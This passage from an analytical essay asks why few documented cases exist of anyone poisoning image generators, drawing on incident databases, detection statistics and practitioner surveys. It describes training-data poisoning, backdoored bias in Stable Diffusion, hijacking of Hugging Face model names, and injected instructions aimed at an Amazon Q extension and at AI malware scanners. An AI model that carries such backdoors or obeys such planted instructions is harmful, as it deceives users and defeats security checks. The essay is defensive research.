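The strongest objection to this ranking is that some attackers act from spite, ideology or a wish for attention, without first weighing their options. The intern at ByteDance risked a promising career over a quarrel about computing power. Poison Fountain's supporters keep distributing faulty code, though they have no way of knowing whether the poisoning works.

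Counting spite as a benefit can rescue the rule, but then the rule doesn't help predict what anyone will do. Poisoning a model would score highly for a man who enjoys the thought of it enough to value it at a million dollars, but any behaviour can be explained this way after the event.

Only part of the rule depends on what people want. Hatred doesn't make a poisoned picture more likely to survive a company's captioning software, and a furious outsider still can't change Adobe's training. The main obstacle for outsiders is the low chance of success, which is the same whatever their motive. Fanatics may try more often, though, and with enough poor attempts, one could eventually succeed.

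The objection is much more serious for insiders, because fear of punishment is their main deterrent. In the invented example, the employee's score would rise from −$20,200 to $9,800 if she didn't care about getting caught, far better than any of the outsider's options. An employee who has already decided to resign, or who believes the company is doing something evil, might not care. The ranking could therefore have the first two suspects in the wrong order.

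Attackers who want attention face a different problem, because the alternatives to poisoning may not work for them. Thousands of people have published offensive AI pictures, so one more won't make anyone famous. The first person to poison a popular image generator and prove it would be in the news around the world, and security researchers would discuss the attack for years. A faked screenshot wouldn't get that attention.

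## What the shortage of known cases shows

There seems to be no documented case of anyone poisoning an image generator to make it produce disturbing pictures. Perhaps hardly anyone has tried, people have tried and failed, or a few have succeeded undetected, and each of these possibilities would leave different evidence.

### Three collections of incidents

Three organisations keep large public collections of things that have gone wrong with AI. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) describes attacks on AI systems and the techniques used. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of many kinds of harm, often from the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news stories.

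The July 2026 release of ATLAS contains 68 case studies. MITRE labels 50 of them exercises, meaning that someone was testing or demonstrating an attack, and 18 of them incidents. None of the 68 involves a poisoned image generator. Searches of the other two collections in December 2026 found no documented case either. Those collections are much larger, and a search can miss an entry that uses unexpected words. These are the closest matches:

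| Entry | Collection | Why it isn't a documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual and violent pictures from Microsoft's Copilot Designer | AI Incident Database | No known attacker |
| Child abuse material in Stable Diffusion's training data | AI Incident Database | No known poisoner |
| Celebrity pornography made by 4chan users | AI Incident Database | Users asked for the pictures |
| PoisonGPT | AI Incident Database, ATLAS | A demonstration on a language model |
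| Tay | AI Incident Database, ATLAS | A chatbot, and possibly not poisoning |
| Sexual pictures made with Storm-2139's tools | ATLAS | Users asked for the pictures |
| Nightshade | OECD monitor | No reported harm from disturbing pictures |

Counting the entries in an incident database without reading them would be misleading. One such database includes PoisonGPT, although Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) calls it a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt".

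Two of MITRE's 18 incidents involve poisoned training data. One is Tay. In the other, someone uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a site where security companies share suspicious files. Several companies began classifying the copies as that ransomware, even though most of the copies wouldn't run. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports and found all the files had the same creation time. MITRE lists the culprit as unknown and gives no motive. So people outside research sometimes poison training data, and investigators can find the poisoned data without learning who made it or why.

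The OECD's monitor distinguishes hazards, which could plausibly cause harm, from incidents, which already have. Its entry *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* classes Nightshade as a hazard because the coverage reports no concrete harm. An AI system assigns these labels, not very consistently. Seven of the entry's eight articles, all from December 2023, appear to reprint or link to the same piece from The Conversation, yet the system labelled three of them hazards, two incidents and two background information.

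The monitor has recorded data poisoning elsewhere. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) reports that a covert trade in planting false data in large AI models is already spreading misinformation and disrupting markets. This makes it less likely that the monitor would leave out a widely reported attack on an image generator.

Even so, the collections have large gaps. ATLAS includes neither the ByteDance intern case nor NullBulge's fake extension, although journalists around the world covered both. MITRE (2026) says it now updates ATLAS monthly and has made it easier for outsiders to propose case studies. Later releases may contain cases that the July release lacks, and the 68 cases partly reflect what people chose to submit.

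Specialists on data poisoning haven't found many real cases of any kind. In a long memorandum on the subject, the Israeli security institute INSS (2026) lists four prominent "real-world" examples. Two were research: the work on LAION and Wikipedia, and a 2018 study that used data on the drug warfarin. The others are Tay and the Pravda network, which the institute describes as state-level poisoning of AI and Wikipedia. Vectra AI, a security company with a commercial reason to stress the danger, says in *Data poisoning* that it found no figure for how often data poisoning happens in any analyst report or survey it checked.

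### None found out of 300

Suppose an inspector picks 300 models at random from a sharing site, tests them all and finds no poison. If the tests never miss and a share *p* of the site's models are poisoned, the chance of this result is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

When *p* is 1%, the chance is about 5%. A true share above 1% would make the inspector's result very unlikely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. For a reasonably large number of models *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*.

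Real tests do miss things. If a test spots a poisoned model with probability *d*, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). For 300 models, it works out as follows:

| Chance of spotting a poisoned model | Upper bound on the poisoned share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% |

If the inspector has a 1% chance of spotting the poison in a poisoned model, finding none doesn't rule out that every model on the site is poisoned, because the inspector would still have a 5% chance of that result if they all were.

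These numbers are illustrative, since no one seems to have published such an inspection. The calculation also assumes a random sample. If the inspector tests only the most popular models, the bound doesn't apply to the obscure ones, where a troll might hide more easily.

A 2% chance of detection is plausible. If an attacker picks one prompt at random from 50,000 that people might type, an inspector who tries 1,000 of them has a 2% chance of trying that one. Side effects of the poisoning would raise the chance of detection, but a careful attacker would try to remove them.

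Even a tiny share of poisoned files could matter on a large site. If one in 10,000 of the roughly 870,000 LoRAs added to Civitai each month were poisoned, the site would gain about 87 poisoned files a month. An inspector with a 20% chance of spotting each one would have to test 150,000 files and find nothing before ruling out a share that high.

The incident collections are weaker evidence than an inspection of a sample of models would be, because an attack appears in them only if someone notices a disturbing picture, suspects the training, investigates it and publishes the result. Suppose half of successful attacks lead to a complaint, a fifth of those complaints lead to an investigation of the training, and a fifth of the investigations become public. Only 2% of successful attacks would then become documented cases, and there would be a 36% chance that 50 successful attacks produced none.

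If half of all attacks became documented cases, five attacks would have only a 3% chance of producing none. The rate for large attacks on well-known services is probably closer to this. If a popular generator gave thousands of customers the same hateful cartoon for an ordinary word, journalists would investigate and the company would have trouble hiding the cause. The lack of known cases is therefore good evidence that such attacks are rare, but we can infer little from it about smaller ones, such as a poisoned LoRA with 200 users.

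### Few people try

If few people try the attack, those with the necessary skills and access should be using them for something else. MITRE's 18 incidents fit this prediction well, because most involve theft, fraud or spying. For example, two people in China fooled a tax office's facial recognition system and collected $77 million through false invoices.

Another attacker had the patience a troll would need to spread a poisoned add-on. This person published a working tool that lets AI systems send email through the company Postmark, and waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week. An update then secretly copied every email to the attacker. Someone who wins the trust of that many users can read their private messages, which most criminals would value more than upsetting them.

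People who want offensive pictures can also get them without tampering with a model. According to MITRE, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to enter the company's Azure OpenAI service. The group's tools bypassed the safeguards, and users made sexual pictures of celebrities with them. AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* describes users of the message board making similar pictures with a reportedly leaked copy of the open model. 4chan is an obvious place to look for trolls who might poison a generator, but its users could already make offensive pictures with less effort.

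If few people try, failed attempts should be rare too. Failures are hard to count, but some do become public in other areas of AI security. In July 2025, someone slipped an instruction to delete users' files into an extension for Amazon's programming assistant, Amazon Q. The instruction reached users four days later, but a syntax error kept it from running. Researchers also found malware with a message instructing AI scanners to report no malware, which didn't work on any of the models they tested. MITRE lists both as incidents even though neither attack succeeded. No similar failure involving disturbing pictures has become public, which modestly supports the explanation that few people try.

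On the other hand, Nightshade's popularity shows that many people will try to poison training data if someone gives them an easy program for it. Nobody is known to have released a similar program for making other people's generators produce gore. Attempts might therefore be rare because there isn't a convenient tool, in which case they could increase quickly if someone released one.

### Attempts fail

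If people often try and fail, there should be many poisoned images where developers collect their data but very little effect on finished models. The size of the datasets alone would defeat many attempts. Matsumoto (2025), in *how spamming stylized images can poison the (gen AI) well*, imagines a dataset of 200 million pictures, 2 million of which are faces. An attacker targeting faces would need to poison only a share of those 2 million, but even 0.1% would take 2,000 pictures, and all of them would have to survive the developer's selection. Matsumoto calls poisoning at this stage "mostly an academic or state-level risk".

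The dataset is invented, and nobody has shown that 0.1% would be enough to change how a model draws faces. The real requirement could be higher or lower. The attacker would also have to get past AI-written captions and filters for explicit pictures, so it's plausible that most amateur attempts would fail.

There's less evidence that many people have tried this. Poison that failed to affect a model might still be in the dataset, but Carlini and colleagues found no malicious picture swaps when they searched. Their search covered only one kind of poisoning and ended in 2022. Still, if thousands of people were trying this attack, someone would probably have found a few of their pictures by now.

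Failed model files would be even harder to find. When researchers trained LoRAs on a few mislabelled pictures in the standard way, the hidden content rarely or never appeared. If a troll uploaded a file like that, it would look like any other amateur add-on and nobody would complain. The troll might stay quiet too, because admitting to a failed attack would be embarrassing and could get the account closed.

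Retraining could also end an attack before anyone recognises it. If a company replaces its generator every few months with one trained on different data, poison in the old version disappears with it. Light customisation removes poison less reliably, as the cat experiment showed.

### Attacks that nobody recognises

If attacks are succeeding unrecognised, some should be discovered late, and some complaints about strange pictures should lack a full explanation. Late discoveries and unexplained complaints do occur, though both can have innocent causes. The birthday cakes in CC3M affected models for years before Huang and colleagues reported them. The pictures that Adobe's school software produced still have no public explanation.

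Companies have good reasons to keep attacks private, because an announcement could scare customers, help someone copy the method or lead to a lawsuit. ByteDance confirmed its intern's interference only after rumours had spread on social media, and the story might never have become public without a leak. MITRE (2024) launched a website where organisations can report AI incidents, and these reports can help defenders without adding to the public count.

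Some poison is also very hard to spot. MITRE warns in *Poison Training Data* that the resulting weaknesses "may not be easily detectable". In *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*, researchers hid social biases in image generators for an estimated $10 to $15 per attack. They tested hundreds of fine-tuned models and generated more than 200,000 pictures. The biased pictures still matched their prompts, so a tester who didn't know which bias to look for would have had trouble noticing it.

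A hateful cartoon in place of a cat is much harder to miss than a subtle bias. People seem more likely to notice such a picture and misjudge its cause than to miss it entirely.

AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Copilot Designer Reportedly Generated Inappropriate AI Images* describes engineer Shane Jones's complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission about the tool's sexual and violent pictures. Jones wrote that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. A poisoner could have caused this, but there is no known evidence of one. A generator can learn the same association from ordinary pictures of women posing with cars.

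### Deformed bodies and Charlie Kirk's face

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, and users were soon sharing its grotesque pictures of people. A request for a woman lying on grass could produce a tangle of limbs. No attacker is known to have caused this. Many users blamed the company for removing nude pictures from the training data, which they thought had left the model with too few examples of human bodies. In July, the company acknowledged that the model hadn't met its community's expectations, and in October it released an improved version, Stable Diffusion 3.5.

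Yet the pictures looked a lot like what the public had heard poisoning would do. Six months earlier, Stuff South Africa had republished an article on Nightshade that warned, under the heading "Symptoms of poisoning", that generators might start having trouble with hands again, or draw six-legged dogs and deformed couches. Nightshade was already available when Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came out, so an artist who saw the model's pictures could reasonably have wondered whether the poison was working.

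The same confusion could protect a real saboteur. If an employee had deliberately damaged the model, users would probably still have blamed the missing nude pictures, because that explanation was plausible and suited people who already disliked the company's safety policy. Only someone with the training records or an earlier version of the model could have tested that explanation properly.

People can also see poisoning where there may be no effect. Charlie Kirk, an American conservative commentator, died in a shooting in September 2025. On 23 September, someone posted a clip with Kirk's face swapped onto a laughing streamer. Know Your Meme's *Charlie Kirk Face Swaps / Kirkified Memes* describes how similar pictures spread to TikTok the next month. A rumour then spread that these faces were so common online that image generators had begun giving Kirk's features to other people.

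Matsumoto tries to explain this in an essay, but the only evidence for the effect is that "a few users on Youtube" had noticed distorted faces. Matsumoto didn't test any models. Know Your Meme's account of the trend doesn't mention poisoned generators, and no one appears to have published a measurement of the effect.

The timing makes the rumour doubtful. Matsumoto published the essay on 20 December, less than three months after the first clip. Any model whose developers had stopped collecting data before 23 September couldn't have learned from the memes. The rumour could be true of a newly trained model only if a company had collected the pictures, trained on them and released the model within those three months.

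Matsumoto suggests a faster way. Companies sometimes adjust a finished generator using people's ratings of its pictures, or another AI system that has learned which pictures people like. If users keep giving high ratings to faces with Kirk's proportions, the generator could produce more of them after its next update, even if nobody adds memes to the original dataset. This could happen in principle, but nobody has confirmed the effect it would explain.

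The rumour would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give the same prompts to versions of a generator from before and after September 2025, then use face-recognition software to compare the results with photos of Kirk. They could also show the pictures to people without saying which version made them. If viewers saw Kirk just as often in the older pictures, the memes probably affected the viewers and not the generator.

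Even a positive result might not count as a documented case of poisoning, because most people who shared the memes were presumably joking and not trying to change a model.

### What companies tell researchers

Because so little is public, researchers have also asked people who build AI systems. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations. Twenty-five said they didn't have the right tools to protect their machine learning systems. When asked which attack would hurt them most, more organisations chose poisoning than any other. These answers show that companies worried about poisoning, but not that they had experienced it. Some of the worry seems to have come from a single famous event, as one financial technology company mentioned Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

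In the survey *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues (2023) asked 139 practitioners directly about attacks. Some said that systems in use had been attacked. Organisations that had already faced threats or expected to become a target had more defences, and people who knew more about machine learning security saw the threats differently. This could keep the number of known cases low, because a company that has never noticed an attack may spend little on protection, and its staff may then be less likely to recognise the first one.

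Interviews with 21 practitioners support the same conclusion. In *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*, Jaron Mink and colleagues (2023) found that the practitioners often struggled to judge the risk and that their employers gave them little reason to work on it. An engineer in that position who gets a strange picture will probably look for a bug first.

In another study, *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), Grosse and colleagues combined published reports with newly collected ones into a database of 32 security incidents. They traced many of the incidents to organizations not following ordinary security and privacy practices. They also complained that published reports omit so much about the company and its system that researchers can't properly study attackers' motives. So even if someone documented a poisoned image generator, the report might not include the attacker's motive.

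We can't tell from these studies how often people attack image generators. The researchers relied on people who agreed to take part, worked on many kinds of AI, and could report only what their companies had noticed.

### Are the laboratory attacks realistic?

Some researchers think the shortage of real cases reflects badly on their own field. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that real attackers use simple tricks rather than the attacks academics design, which require detailed calculations about a model. MITRE includes one of their examples, in which criminals made fake login pages and altered the company logos by hand to fool an AI detector. The altered logos fooled the part of the system that recognised logos, but other parts still caught the pages.

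Testing a model on its own can also exaggerate the danger. The cat experiment left out a company's output filters, and critics can fairly say that few people have the control over fine-tuning that it assumed.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) compares the assumptions behind the six most-studied attacks on AI with answers from 271 practitioners. It reports that every threat model matched at least some real systems, but that researchers often assumed attackers had access to information that is rarely available in practice. This supports the critics' view that attackers rarely have the necessary access, but not the stronger claim that the attacks are impossible outside a laboratory.

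Defenders of the research can also point out that outsiders can sometimes gain access to private software. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet. About 70% let outsiders make changes, and the stores contained more than 1,000 AI models. An attacker who found an image generator in a store that allowed changes could replace it without working for the company or its supplier.

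Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated another way to get a poisoned model into a service. When someone deletes an account on Hugging Face, an attacker can register the old name and upload a different model under the same address. Software that still uses the address may download the replacement automatically. The team did this with model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft. The cat experiment didn't show whether a service builder would choose a poisoned model, but this method works without the builder choosing it. However, Unit 42 used its replacement models to run its own code on the computers that loaded them, and a criminal would probably do the same.

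Another argument for studying attacks early is that defences take time. If Carlini and colleagues had waited for a real attack before warning maintainers about expired domains, people would have kept downloading datasets without hashes. But publishing an attack can teach it to someone who wants to use it, so some researchers hold back code or use a cat instead of a kippah in their demonstrations.

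The two sides disagree mostly about priorities. A laboratory attack gives a company good reason to check a model it got from a stranger, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many people are poisoning models. Judging by the records, a company that can afford only one improvement would do best to strengthen its passwords and access controls, which would stop many thieves as well as some poisoners.

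Inspecting randomly chosen files from the sharing sites would help settle how common the attack is. The organisers could secretly mix in files they had poisoned themselves and count how many the inspectors missed. They could then use a measured value of *d* in the upper bound instead of an invented one.
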